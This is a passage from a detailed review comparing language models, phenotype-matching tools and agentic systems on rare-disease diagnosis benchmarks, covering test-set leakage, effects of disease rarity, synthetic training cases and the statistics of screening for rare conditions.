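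Several of the researchers also helped develop Exomiser, as well as the vocabulary and the collection of cases. Automatic marking leaves little room for bias in the scoring, but Exomiser was designed for lists of phenotype terms, while a language model can also read a doctor's full notes.

### Curated profiles and the amount written about a disease

The matching tool scores every disease that curators have entered in its database by the same rule, so a disease known from one publication can rank first if its profile fits the patient. A language model learns from text, so it may only weakly associate a disease with its symptoms if few publications describe them.

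This is a plausible reason for Exomiser's lead, but the evidence for it is limited. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, compared common and very rare diseases that appeared about equally often in text. Language models still did worse on the rarer ones, which suggests that the amount of text is not the whole explanation, but there were too few matched pairs to be sure.

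*A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases* (2025) directly tested six language models on the main findings and causal genes of 10,892 rare diseases. The models recovered only a small part of the curated information on findings, but GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 recovered over 60% of the gene associations.

The researchers then replaced the curated profiles in LIRICAL, another matching tool, with the models' descriptions. On 8,000 patient records, LIRICAL ranked diseases almost as well as it had with the originals. Language models may therefore contain more useful knowledge about rare diseases than their diagnoses reflect. A matching tool compares the patient with every disease in its database, whereas a language model has to generate the right name without such a list.

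Curated profiles also depend on the literature to some extent, because curators can record only published findings. In the data that Jiang, Peng and their co-workers used, the median profile had 12 entries across all 8,553 candidate diseases, but 52 across the diseases that were correct answers in the test. The benchmark therefore over-represents diseases with unusually detailed profiles, and a matching tool might do worse on a typical rare disease.

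### Profiles and test cases from the same papers

A more serious problem is that the curators often used the same publications to write the profiles and compile the test cases. If a paper describes a patient with an unusual combination of findings, that combination may appear in both the patient's record and the disease's profile. The matching tool then has an unfair advantage, because it is comparing the patient with a profile based partly on that same patient.

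Jiang and colleagues measured this overlap in a later release of Phenopacket Store with 10,377 cases. For 75% of the cases, the profile of the correct disease had at least one entry that cited the paper that reported the patient. For 20%, the whole profile came from that paper.

Removing every profile entry whose only source was the patient's own paper lowered recall at 1 for two matching tools on 2,227 test cases. Recall fell from 44.8% to 12.2% for Phenomizer and from 48.7% to 17.2% for LIRICAL.

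Deleting any information from a profile might make a tool less accurate, so the researchers ran a control on 597 cases. Removing the entries from the patient's own paper reduced Phenomizer's recall at 1 from 42.4% to 19.4%, while removing the same number of similar entries from other papers did not reduce it. Recall at 1 also fell from 37.2% to 15.8% among patients whose disease kept some of its entries, so the drop was not due only to diseases that lost their whole profile.

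The corrected scores may understate accuracy on new patients, though. A paper often describes several people with the same disease, so removing its entries also removes what the curators learned from the other patients. Among papers that supplied a single test case, Phenomizer's recall at 1 fell less sharply, from 55.6% to 34.8%, but this group had only 135 cases.

Jiang and colleagues did not test Exomiser, but it uses the same kind of profiles, so the overlap probably inflated its 35.5% too. These results don't show by how much. A fall of 12 percentage points would erase its lead over o1-preview, and both of the other tools fell by more than 30.

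The language models may have had a similar advantage. The case reports were public, so some were probably in the models' training data, and the correction doesn't address that. A fair comparison would need cases that were still unpublished when the models were trained and the profiles were written.

After the correction, the language models were no longer clearly behind. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, had a recall at 1 of 16.6%, against 12.2% for Phenomizer and 17.2% for LIRICAL. These scores are lower than those Reese and colleagues reported, partly because the marking was stricter about subtypes.

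The two kinds of system also tend to succeed on different patients. Jiang and colleagues trained a small program to decide, for each patient, how much weight to give each system's list. Combining DeepSeek-V4-Flash with Phenomizer this way gave a recall at 1 of 21.8%, higher than either achieved alone.

### Results from newer models

The most prominent recent result on the benchmark is from RaDaR, a 32-billion-parameter language model that Chen and colleagues trained on real and artificial rare-disease cases. They report that RaDaR scored 48.17% and beat both the other language models and the matching tools, including Exomiser run without genetic data.

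RaDaR's 48.17% is recall at 5, so it is not comparable with Exomiser's 35.5% recall at 1. Reese and colleagues report no recall at 5, but Exomiser's must lie between its 46.3% at 3 and 58.5% at 10. Exomiser gained 12.2 points over the seven places from fourth to tenth, an average of 1.7 per place. Each further place usually adds less than the one before, so the fourth and fifth probably added at least 3.5 points together. That puts Exomiser's recall at 5 at about 50% or more, slightly above RaDaR's.

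Chen and colleagues ran Exomiser themselves and used recall at 5 for both systems. But if RaDaR beat it, Exomiser must have scored less than 48.17% in their test, which is lower than the earlier results imply. One possible reason is their marking rules, which they describe for other sets of cases but not for this one. A rule that gave no credit for the wrong subtype would penalise Exomiser heavily, since it names subtypes without the genetic data needed to choose between them. The cases may also have differed, because the number of cases is 5,213 in the paper's text but 5,627 in a figure.

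RaDaR's result is therefore good evidence that a fairly small language model can now come close to Exomiser on these cases, but not that it performs better. RaDaR's training data included published case reports, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out leakage. On RareBench, another set of cases described by phenotype terms, LIRICAL had the highest recall at 1 of the systems they tested.

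The benchmark's format may also understate how well language models would do with full records. At Peking Union Medical College Hospital, RaDaR's recall at 5 was 66.9% when it read patients' notes and 35.1% when it received only phenotype terms. But software had extracted those terms from the notes, so some of the drop may come from extraction errors that an expert would have avoided.

Other studies have used different releases of Phenopacket Store, which makes small differences between their scores hard to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues list a recall at 1 of 41.4% for RareSeek, a medical language model that can search a database linking diseases, genes and findings. Most language models without such a database scored between 19.2% and 23.6%. If RareSeek's database draws on the same papers as the test cases, its score could be inflated in the same way as the matching tools' scores.

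In *One Score, Two Decisions*, a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had a recall at 1 of 22.4% with reasoning switched on for diseases that affect fewer than 1 person in 100,000. The researchers' own matching tool reached 25.6% without using entries from each patient's own paper, and the difference could be due to chance. The study also included Exomiser but scored it on ranking genes, so its result can't be compared with these.

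None of these newer studies repeats the original comparison using a 2026 model and the same marking rules. The 12-point gap applies to models from around 2024, and more recent results suggest it has narrowed.

### The same test in ten languages

Most medical literature is in English, so a language model might do worse when a doctor describes a patient in another language. Chimirri and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and Meditron3-70B on 4,917 cases from Phenopacket Store, covering 360 diseases. They chose cases whose phenotype terms had official translations into Chinese, Czech, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Spanish and Turkish. A program inserted the translated terms into sentences that doctors or medical researchers had written in each language. The models had to answer in English, which let the researchers mark every answer the same way.

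| Model | Recall at 1, English | Lowest other language | Highest other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.9% | 16.9% (Japanese) | 20.6% (Dutch) |
| Meditron3-70B | 15.4% | 13.4% (Czech) | 16.9% (Japanese) |

The differences between languages were statistically significant but small, and English had no consistent advantage. GPT-4o performed worst in Japanese, the language in which Meditron3 performed best. GPT-4o's published percentage for Japanese excludes 247 prompts for which it gave no usable diagnosis. Counting those as failures lowers its recall at 1 to 16.1%.

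About 43% of web pages are in English and 1% in Czech, yet GPT-4o did almost as well in Czech as in English. It can apparently apply what it learned from English text to questions in another language. This doesn't rule out an effect from the amount of text about a disease, because every language version of the test asked about the same diseases.

The prompts contained standard medical terms translated by experts. A doctor's notes in Turkish or Czech would include abbreviations and informal wording, which could be harder for a model to interpret. All ten languages are fairly common online, so the results may not apply to languages with much less online text.

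## How test scores change with disease rarity and with the source of the cases

When Reese and colleagues compared language models with Exomiser, the best model put the right disease first for 23.6% of patients. Language models have scored two or three times as high on other collections of rare-disease cases. Nguyen and colleagues pooled 15 studies with 39,529 cases and found that the right disease came first in 43.3% of cases on average (recall at 1). The 19 results in that average ranged from 19.3% to 82.0%, and almost none of the variation is due to chance.

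To try to explain the variation in results, Nguyen and colleagues had planned to compare plain language models with systems that had extra tools or training, and free text with phenotype terms. Results still varied widely within each group, so they compared the test sets instead. Pooled recall at 1 was 52.0% on RareBench, which combines cases from several sources, and 21.7% on Phenopacket Store, the collection that Reese and colleagues used.

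Part of this 30-point gap comes from the choice of systems. Two of the six RareBench results came from systems with extra tools, while both Phenopacket Store results came from plain models. But plain models also scored higher on RareBench, between 32.3% and 55.0%.

### Rarity across test sets

Phenopacket Store contains more ultra-rare diseases, those that affect fewer than 1 person in a million. The table compares six test sets. RAMEDIS and LIRICAL are parts of RareBench, and LIRICAL here refers to a set of cases, not the matching tool of the same name.

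| Test set | Diseases | Cases per disease | Ultra-rare share of diseases | Recall at 1, plain language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Rare Disease List | 66 | 2.3 | 1.7% | 64.5% |
| RAMEDIS | 74 | 8.4 | about 5% | 35.5–42.5% |
| RareBench as a whole | 301–421 | 3.7 | 29.3% | 14.6–46.0% |
| MAC Medline | 301 | 1.0 | 30.1% | 16.2–19.7% |
| LIRICAL | 252 | 1.5 | about 45% | 25.7–38.1% |
| Phenopacket Store | 360–694 | 7.2–8.5 | 52.8% | 15.4–23.6% |

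Nguyen and colleagues fitted a line through results like these and found that recall at 1 fell by 5.8 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the share of ultra-rare diseases. They call this analysis exploratory because they chose it after seeing the data. It also uses only a few test sets, which differ in much more than rarity, including which models researchers ran on them. The shares are approximate because the team could link only 49.1% of the diseases in Phenopacket Store to Orphanet, the catalogue that supplied the prevalence figures.

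Even if the line is accurate, it explains less than half of the 30-point gap in recall between the two main test sets. Their shares of ultra-rare cases differ by 23.5 points, and for that difference the line predicts a recall gap of about 14 points.

MAC Medline is a clear exception to the trend. It has almost the same share of ultra-rare diseases as RareBench, but the best plain models scored 16% to 20% on MAC Medline and 32% to 46% on RareBench. Scores on RAMEDIS and LIRICAL also do not fit the trend, because they overlap even though LIRICAL has about nine times the share of ultra-rare diseases.

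MAC Medline has a single case for almost every disease, while RareBench has several. A model that recognises a disease in one patient tends to recognise it in others, so a few familiar diseases with many cases can raise the overall score.

### Rarity within one test set

Jiang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in *One Score, Two Decisions*. They split the cases in Phenopacket Store by prevalence, so every patient's record had the same format and every model answered the same prompt. They set the cutoff at 1 person in 100,000, ten times the threshold for an ultra-rare disease.

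| System | Recall at 1, at least 1 in 100,000 | Recall at 1, below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40.6% | 4.3% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 46.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.5% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| The researchers' matching tool | 31.4% | 25.6% |

All the language models did much worse on the rarer diseases. The larger models' scores fell less, mostly because they did better on the rarer diseases; larger and smaller models scored similarly on the others. When the diseases were divided into narrower bands of rarity, Qwen2.5-VL-32B's recall was 45.8% for diseases that affect 1 to 9 people in 100,000, 18.2% for those that affect 1 to 9 in a million, and 0.4% for ultra-rare diseases.

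These figures weight every patient equally, which exaggerates the effect of rarity. The less rare group has 1,167 patients but only 81 diseases, and 405 of the patients have neurofibromatosis type 1, a well-known genetic disorder that causes tumours on nerves. Suppose a model diagnoses 90% of those 405 patients and 10% of the patients with each of the other 80 diseases. Its recall is 38% if every patient counts equally and 11% if every disease counts equally.

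The real results follow this pattern. When Jiang and colleagues gave each disease equal weight, the small models' recall fell from about 40% to about 10% for the less rare group and stayed between 1% and 5% for the rarer group. Recall was therefore two to six times higher for the less rare diseases, compared with roughly nine to 25 times higher when every patient counted equally.

Missing prevalence data can distort the comparison too. Orphanet gives a prevalence for only 372 of the 780 diseases in the collection. Language models did about as badly on the diseases with no listed prevalence as on the very rare ones. Jiang and colleagues put the unlisted diseases in a separate group, because counting them as less rare would have lowered the less rare group's score to about 19%.

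*RareArena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger test set, with 49,760 cases built from published case reports and covering 4,597 rare diseases. In contrast to the earlier result, it found that accuracy did not decline as diseases became rarer, according to Jiang and colleagues. Scores depended instead on how often the medical literature mentions a disease.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that the effect of prevalence does not show up in RareArena because it includes only diseases with a published case. But the patients in Phenopacket Store also come from published reports, so this cannot fully explain why the two studies disagree. RareArena also includes non-genetic diseases and gives models a written account instead of a list of terms, and either difference could contribute to the disagreement.

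GPT-4o scored much higher on RareArena when the cases gave more information. Its recall at 1 was 33.1% when cases stopped before any confirmatory tests and 64.2% when they included them. The version with confirmatory tests has fewer cases (22,901), so a different mix of patients may account for some of the increase.

### Why rarer diseases may be harder to diagnose

One reason is the shortage of training cases. The real case reports that Chen and colleagues used to train RaDaR covered only 3.5% of ultra-rare diseases.

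Sparse literature also gives an incomplete picture of how a disease can present. Suppose 30% of patients with some disease have seizures, but doctors have published only three cases. There is a 34% chance (0.7³) that none of the three had seizures. A model or a curator that relies on those reports could then wrongly count seizures as evidence against the disease.

Hospitals usually record diagnoses using the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), but more than half of Orphanet's entries have no direct ICD equivalent, according to Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIMIC-RD*. A patient's record may therefore carry only the code for a broader group of diseases. A developer who uses these codes as labels will miss some patients with rare diseases and train the model on the wrong diagnosis for others.

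Rarity matters less if a model has had enough training on the disease. The clearest example is MINT, whose recall at 1 fell from 47.6% on diseases in its training set to 7.0% on diseases outside it. Both figures are for rare diseases, so rarity alone cannot explain the gap unless the unseen diseases were also much rarer. MINT has only 3 billion parameters, and a larger model would probably have learned more about the unseen diseases from its general training.

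Accuracy can fall on a new test set for reasons other than unfamiliar diseases. Nguyen and colleagues point out that RareSeek's recall at 1 fell from 68.4% on records from the institutions that supplied its training data to 39.2% on RareBench. But *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that RareSeek scored 71.9% on 283 patients from other hospitals, so moving to a new hospital did not reduce its accuracy. The change of format is a likelier cause of the fall, because the RareBench cases contain only phenotype terms, whereas both sets of hospital records contain full notes.

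### Data leakage

A model can legitimately learn about a disease from other patients' case reports, because it can apply that knowledge to a new patient. Data leakage occurs only when the training data include the test patient's own report. Nguyen and colleagues judged the risk of leakage to be high for 18 of the 19 results they pooled.

The exception was the result on MAC Medline, which consists of case reports published after 2022. Models scored much lower on it than on RareBench, although the diseases are similarly rare. Another reason for this gap may be that the older RareBench cases were more likely to be in the models' training data. The two datasets also differ in the number of cases per disease, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap is due to this leakage.

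Leakage also makes it uncertain how well matching tools work for rarer diseases. The tool built by Jiang and colleagues lost little accuracy on rarer diseases, but its recall at 1 of 25.6% was measured after the milder of two corrections for overlap, which removed only findings whose only source was the patient's own paper. When they removed every finding that the paper supported, including those also supported by other papers, recall at 1 fell to 5.2%.

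The stricter correction removes some genuine knowledge, so 5.2% is probably too low. But 25.6% may be too high, because a single curator's account created 98.7% of the patient records and contributed about 21,800 entries to the disease profiles. Checking which paper supports a finding cannot remove the effect of the same person contributing to both. Jiang and colleagues also tested the tool on three outside case collections, and the results supported the upper half of the range.

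The tool scored 9.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 19.3% on 2,441 patients who had a very rare disease and whose matching findings did not depend on the papers reporting their cases. These patients' diseases had much less detailed profiles, which put the tool at a disadvantage.

Private hospital records are a safer test because models are unlikely to have seen them, but the notes may contain the diagnosis. Chen and colleagues therefore cut each record off just before the first explicit mention of the diagnosis. Some clues can remain, such as a specialised test that a doctor ordered because they already suspected the disease.

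### Findings from other conditions in hospital records

A published case report usually focuses on findings related to the rare disease. A hospital record also contains findings from the patient's other conditions, complications and treatment. To test models on such records, Eiz AlDin and colleagues took 1,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. They used a language model to find mentions of rare diseases in the notes, and four medical students checked the results. In 145 cases, at least three students agreed that the patient had a rare disease.

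Software then converted each patient's discharge summary into phenotype terms, with an average of 128 per patient, compared with 16 in the cases that Reese and colleagues used. Five open models received these terms and had to name the ten most likely rare diseases.

The best of them, Llama 3.3 70B, found 40.1% of the 192 rare diseases within its ten guesses and ranked 20.3% first. Counted by patient, it found the correct disease within ten guesses in 35.2% of cases. OpenBioLLM 70B, a version of Llama 3 with extra medical training, found only 26.3% of the diseases.

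Unrelated findings can obscure a rare disease. Suppose a database has profiles of 8,000 diseases, and each of a patient's findings has a 3% chance of appearing in the profile of a disease the patient does not have. If the patient has 16 findings, probably no wrong disease would match six or more of them. With 128 findings, about 1,500 wrong diseases would. A correct diagnosis that matches six findings would therefore stand out when the patient has 16 findings, but not when there are 128. Giving more weight to unusual findings helps, but some of the unrelated findings will also be unusual.

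Yang and colleagues found evidence of this effect in 4,306 hospital records from the institutions that supplied RareSeek's training data. They grouped the patients by how many of their extracted findings matched the profile of their actual disease. They then ran Exomiser twice, first on all the findings and then on only the matching ones.

| Matching findings | Patients | Share of all the patient's findings | Exomiser recall at 5, all findings | Exomiser recall at 5, matching findings only |
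|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 2,368 | 31% | 14.5% | 12.7% |
| 2–4 | 1,675 | 24% | 13.4% | 36.9% |
| 5 or more | 263 | 14% | 13.4% | 42.7% |

Exomiser did no better on patients with more findings that matched their disease until the researchers removed the findings that didn't match. The extra matching findings had come with an even larger number of irrelevant ones. The researchers used the correct diagnosis to decide which findings to keep, which no doctor could do in practice. The improved scores therefore show how much the irrelevant findings hurt performance, but not how much a real filter could help.

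Removing irrelevant findings did not help the first group, which makes up 55% of the patients. For each of these patients, at most one extracted finding matched the disease, so the main problem was missing information. The extraction software may have overlooked relevant findings, or the patients may not have had the typical ones.

Eiz AlDin and colleagues argue that missing information was not the main cause of the failures in MIMIC-RD, since most patients had at least one finding from their disease's profile. One match is weak evidence, though, because a single finding can belong to more than 1,000 rare diseases. The researchers also found that the diseases the models named correctly overlapped much more with the patient's findings than the diseases they missed, which suggests that the missed diseases were harder to identify from those findings.

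The study's 35.2% figure is based on 145 patients, so its margin of error is about eight percentage points either way. A rare disease mentioned in the notes may be an old diagnosis that had little to do with the hospital stay, in which case few of the 128 findings would point to it. The researchers did not test whether shortening the lists improved accuracy, so they did not directly measure the effect of irrelevant findings. They also tested only fairly small open models, all now well behind the best.

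### Full notes and lists of phenotype terms

Models do much better on hospital records when they receive the full notes rather than only phenotype terms. RaDaR's recall was lower with phenotype terms alone at all three Chinese hospitals where Chen and colleagues compared the two, including Peking Union. At a fourth hospital, in Singapore, they tested it only on full notes.

| Hospital | Patients | Recall at 5, full notes | Recall at 5, phenotype terms only |
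|---|---|---|---|
| Peking Union | 211 | 66.9% | 35.1% |
| Xuanwu | 35 | 72.6% | 28.6% |
| Xijing | 27 | 84.1% | 55.6% |
| KK Women's and Children's | 61 | 48.1% | not tested |

RareSeek lost even more accuracy when it was given phenotype terms instead of full notes. Its recall at 1 on the 4,306 hospital records fell from 68.4% to 19.2%. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to information that the terms leave out, such as scans, laboratory results, family history, the order in which symptoms appeared and response to treatment.

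In MIMIC-RD, the best model's recall at 5 was 30.3% by patient, close to RaDaR's results on phenotype terms at two of the three Chinese hospitals. Much of the difficulty in MIMIC-RD may therefore come from reducing a record to a list, which removes information about which findings belong together. For example, a note might explain that a patient's low sodium began after a new drug, so a reader would know not to count it as a sign of the rare disease.

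Full notes may also make the task too easy, because a specialist may have written them with a particular diagnosis in mind, even if they never name the disease. A family doctor's notes from two years earlier would be a harder test.

### DeepRare on different test sets

When studies use different systems, it is hard to tell whether a score reflects the system or the cases. DeepRare's results avoid this problem because its developers ran it on seven public test sets. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning*. It uses several language-model agents (programs that work in steps and can call on other software), with access to more than 40 specialised tools and up-to-date reference material.

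According to Nguyen and colleagues, DeepRare's recall at 1 (how often it ranked the correct diagnosis first) ranged from 29% on MIMIC-IV-Rare, a set of hospital cases covering 355 diseases, to 73% on RAMEDIS. RAMEDIS covers only 74 diseases, all metabolic disorders and few of them ultra-rare. Metabolic disorders often cause distinctive changes in blood or urine, which probably makes them easier to identify from a list of findings.

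Rarity does not explain all of the variation. DeepRare scored 70% on MME, which is another part of RareBench, and 56% on LIRICAL, although the median disease in both sets affects about 1 person in 2 million.

Chen and colleagues ran DeepRare on the records from the three Chinese hospitals. Its recall at 5 was about 32% at Peking Union, 37% at Xuanwu and 63% at Xijing, similar to RaDaR's with phenotype terms alone. They could not reproduce the full system because one of its tools was unavailable and they had only part of its library of past cases. Errors in automatically extracting terms also lowered its scores.

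### Looking up information about the disease

If a model has learned little about a disease, it may do better when it can look the disease up. Nguyen and colleagues found a pooled recall at 1 of 52.5% for systems with retrieval, agents or extra training and 35.4% for plain language models. The two groups were tested on different cases, so the difference is not a reliable measure of the benefit. In four papers that compared both kinds of system on the same cases, the improvement ranged from 4.5 to 36 percentage points.

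On LIRICAL, DeepRare's recall at 1 rose from 39.5% to between 51.6% and 56.0% when it could search a library of 67,795 solved cases. A library like this is most useful for diseases that already have solved cases, so it may do little for the rarest ones.

Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*, tried a method that needs no solved cases. Their system, liteOdyssey, gives a language model a written diagnostic procedure and access to public databases. The procedure is to start from the most specific findings, list candidate genes, weigh the evidence for and against each disease, and search again if something remains unexplained. The researchers developed the procedure on 50 cases. After each round, a second model criticised the reasoning and proposed changes, and a clinical expert decided which to accept.

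To separate the effects of the procedure and the databases, they added help in stages and measured GPT-5.4's recall at 1.

| What GPT-5.4 received | LIRICAL (370 cases) | Phenopacket Store, diseases with no Orphanet link (150 cases) | Phenopacket Store, wider sample (573 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's findings | 34.3% | 6.0% | 10.1% |
| An improved prompt | 36.8% | 4.7% | 10.1% |
| The prompt and public databases | 44.9% | 30.7% | 48.7% |
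| The full procedure and its tools | 55.9% | 60.7% | 56.4% |

The databases raised recall by 26 to 39 points on Phenopacket Store, while better instructions alone barely helped. The diseases with no Orphanet link tend to be recently described or poorly indexed, and GPT-5.4 could name few of them from memory. Missing knowledge was therefore a major cause of its low scores. The last step added specialised tools as well as written reasoning, so the further gain is not due to the reasoning alone.

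For the 679 diseases absent from the 50 development cases, the procedure raised recall at 1 from 25.9% to 59.0%, almost the same gain as for all 722 diseases. With the same procedure, a model that uses only 3 billion parameters at a time reached 57.2% on Phenopacket Store, close to GPT-5.4's 59.6%. But on LIRICAL it reached 40.3%, compared with 58.6% for GPT-5.4.

The gain was much smaller in real patients with difficult diagnoses. Nguyen, Gray and colleagues adapted the procedure for the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US programme for patients who remain undiagnosed after ordinary investigations. Among 515 patients the network eventually diagnosed, GPT-5.3's recall at 1 was 16.7% on its own and 20.4% with liteOdyssey. Without the 50 patients used to adapt the procedure, the figures were 15.5% and 19.1%.

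These patients often had unusual symptoms affecting several organs, so a lower score was to be expected. But the improvement also shrank, from 33 percentage points on the public cases to about four. One possible reason is that liteOdyssey can search the medical literature and a resource that links findings to genes, and both may contain information from the papers that described the public test patients. The network's records are private, so these sources are much less likely to contain information about its patients.

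### Training on synthetic cases

Developers can also write artificial cases of diseases that have few real ones. RaDaR, which physicians have since used in a randomised trial, learned from 49,170 published cases and 104,666 synthetic ones. Chen and colleagues created up to 30 sets of findings for each disease in this way:

1. They picked up to three common findings from the disease's Orphanet profile as the main features.
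2. They added other findings at random, with the more frequent ones more likely to appear.
3. They replaced a few findings with broader terms, to imitate vague notes, and a few others with findings from similar diseases.
4. They dropped some findings from the longer lists, since real records are often incomplete.
5. GPT-4o wrote a case from the list without knowing the disease, so that it would not produce a textbook description. It then received the diagnosis and corrected anything implausible.

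With the synthetic cases added, the training data covered 32.8% of ultra-rare diseases. Chen and colleagues also trained versions of a smaller, 14-billion-parameter model on real cases, synthetic cases, or both. Adding synthetic cases to real ones raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points for ultra-rare diseases, the largest gain for any prevalence group. The version trained only on synthetic cases scored 39.1% overall, slightly above the 37.6% for the version trained only on real ones.

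Adding more synthetic cases per disease continued to improve accuracy, but with diminishing returns. In the researchers' fitted curve, accuracy on RareArena is proportional to the number of cases raised to the power 0.082. Doubling the number of cases therefore multiplies accuracy by about 1.06, which would take a model from 40% to about 42%.

On 12,938 RareArena cases held out from training, RaDaR's recall at 5 was 42.5% before confirmatory tests and 70.3% with fuller information. Before confirmatory tests, the best of the other open models, gpt-oss-120b, scored 38.4%. RaDaR's lead over the next-best model at that stage was 1.1 percentage points for diseases that affect 1 to 5 people in 10,000 and 6.9 points for ultra-rare ones, which fits the idea that synthetic cases help most where real ones are scarce. With fuller information, RaDaR performed similarly to DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b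 and did not lead in every prevalence group.

GPT-4o's recall at 5 on the first task was 56.9% in the original RareArena study, but this does not mean it would beat RaDaR. Chen and colleagues kept at most three cases of each disease for their test, which gave very rare diseases more weight than they had in the full collection. They also gave less credit for answers that named only a broad group of diseases. Although both scores come from the same source of cases, these choices alone could account for much of the difference.

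Synthetic cases are limited to what curators have already recorded. Nearly 2,000 rare diseases are still missing from RaDaR's training data because no profile lists their findings. A model trained only on synthetic cases improved somewhat on diseases for which the researchers could not generate any, but it remained less accurate on these than on diseases with synthetic cases.

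## Screening for diseases that few people have

Unlike diagnostic software, which is used for a patient whose doctor is already looking for an explanation, screening software checks large numbers of people, most of whom do not have the disease, and flags a few for further tests. Each false alarm worries a patient and takes up a clinic's time, so a doctor needs to know what share of the flagged people have the disease. This share, called the positive predictive value, can be very low for a rare disease even when the software makes few mistakes.

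### Deriving positive predictive value

Suppose a share p of the population has the disease, and a test has sensitivity s and specificity c. The test correctly flags a share s × p of the population and wrongly flags a share (1 − c) × (1 − p). Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms gives the positive predictive value (PPV):

PPV = s p / (s p + (1 − c)(1 − p))

The table applies this to 200,000 people and a test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

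| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 20,000 | 100 |
| True alarms | 18,000 | 90 |
| False alarms | 9,000 | 9,995 |
| PPV | 67% | 0.9% |

At a prevalence of 1 in 2,000, only one in every 112 flagged people has the disease. Both columns have about the same number of false alarms, but far fewer people have the disease at this prevalence.

The formula is easier to use with odds. The odds of disease after an alarm are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, s / (1 − c). For this test, the ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. At a prevalence of 10%, odds of 1 to 9 become 18 to 9, or 2 to 1. At 1 in 2,000, odds of 1 to 1,999 become 18 to 1,999, or about 1 to 111. For half the alarms to be right at that prevalence, the likelihood ratio would have to be 1,999, so a test with 90% sensitivity would need a specificity of 99.955%.

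### Accuracy, AUROC and precision-recall curves

When 1 in 2,000 people have the disease, a program that never flags anyone is 99.95% accurate but finds none of the 100 patients. The test in the table finds 90 of them, but its accuracy is lower, at 95%.

The AUROC does not show the false alarms either. Because it compares people in pairs, it is the same whether there is one healthy person for each patient or 2,000. A precision-recall curve shows the effect of false alarms by plotting PPV (precision) against sensitivity (recall) as the alarm threshold changes.

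For example, suppose the risk scores of people with and without the disease follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that one threshold gives 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The AUROC is then 0.98 at any prevalence, but the precision-recall curve depends heavily on it:

| Sensitivity | Healthy people flagged | PPV, prevalence 10% | PPV, prevalence 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 67% | 0.9% |
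| 70% | 0.8% | 91% | 4% |
| 50% | 0.17% | 97% | 13% |
| 20% | 0.008% | 99.6% | 55% |

At the lower prevalence, a clinic that wants most of its alarms to be right has to miss about four in five patients with the disease. A precision-recall curve is valid only for the prevalence in its test set. If a quarter of the people in that set have the disease, the curve will greatly overstate precision in a general practice, where the disease is much rarer.

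### RareAlert on patients with and without a rare disease

A test set that contains only patients with rare diseases, such as Phenopacket Store, cannot show how often software wrongly flags people who don't have one. The same is true of the five datasets that Song, Xu and colleagues used in *Initial-Visit Specialty Triage in Rare Diseases Using Large Language Models* to test whether models refer patients to the right specialty.

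Chen, Zhou and colleagues (July 2026) used a mixed test in *RareLens*. RareLens is a set of programs for different stages of rare-disease care. One of them, RareAlert, scores each patient from 0 to 100 on the likelihood of having any rare disease. It is meant for every patient's first visit, so it uses only demographic details, medical history and the physical examination.

To build RareAlert, the researchers had ten language models score each case separately and trained a statistical model to combine the scores. They then trained a single 32-billion-parameter model to reproduce the combined score from the patient's record, so that a clinic could run it on its own computers.

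RareAlert was tested on 31,505 cases, a fifth of the dataset, which had been held back for this purpose. The full dataset came from published case reports and hospital records, and included 42,836 cases with a rare disease and 114,689 without. RareAlert's AUROC was 0.917, slightly above GPT-5's 0.905. Its sensitivity was 77.8%, its specificity 93.5% and its positive predictive value 81.8%.

About 27% of the test cases had a rare disease, far more than in the general population. If 3.5% to 5.9% of people have a rare disease, as Nguengang Wakap and colleagues estimated, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of 30% to 43%. The scores would also need adjusting. If a score of 50 means a 50% risk among the test cases, it would mean a risk of only about 9% in a population where 3.5% of people have a rare disease.

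RareAlert seems to have raised more false alarms in a second test, on 1,287 separate cases, of which 371 had a rare disease. Chen and colleagues compared the software with 23 physicians, who worked both with and without its help. At the screening step, RareLens had a sensitivity of 78.4%, and accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 82.9% across the software, the physicians alone and the physicians with its help. Even if the software's accuracy was at the top of that range, it wrongly flagged at least 15% of the patients without a rare disease, compared with 6.5% in the first test. At that rate, at most 16% of the people it flagged would have a rare disease in a population where 3.5% of people have one, and at most 24% where 5.9% do.

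The unaided physicians found 36.9% of the rare cases and, by the same calculation, wrongly flagged at most about 8% of the other patients. With RareLens, they found 56.9% of the rare cases, and their specificity hardly changed.

The first test may have been too easy because of how the researchers collected the cases. They found the case reports by searching for named rare diseases, while the hospital records came from a single medical centre and covered many specialties. If most of the rare cases were case reports, RareAlert could have learned to tell the two types of document apart. GPT-5 scored nearly as well without this training, so this shortcut probably explains little of the result. But doctors who write case reports tend to select the relevant findings, which would help any model.

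Neither source closely resembles ordinary general practice, so the workload from false alarms there is uncertain. A doctor who sees 30 patients a day would get about two false alarms a day at the first test's specificity, and more than four at a specificity of 85%.

### A screening programme for cardiac amyloidosis

In transthyretin amyloid cardiomyopathy (ATTR-CM), a misfolded protein builds up in the heart muscle. The disease is progressive and fatal, but newer drugs can slow it. Doctors traditionally considered it rare, although many people with heart disease may have it without knowing. Other conditions can cause the same early symptoms, and the main test to confirm the disease, a nuclear scan, is too expensive to give to everyone with heart failure.

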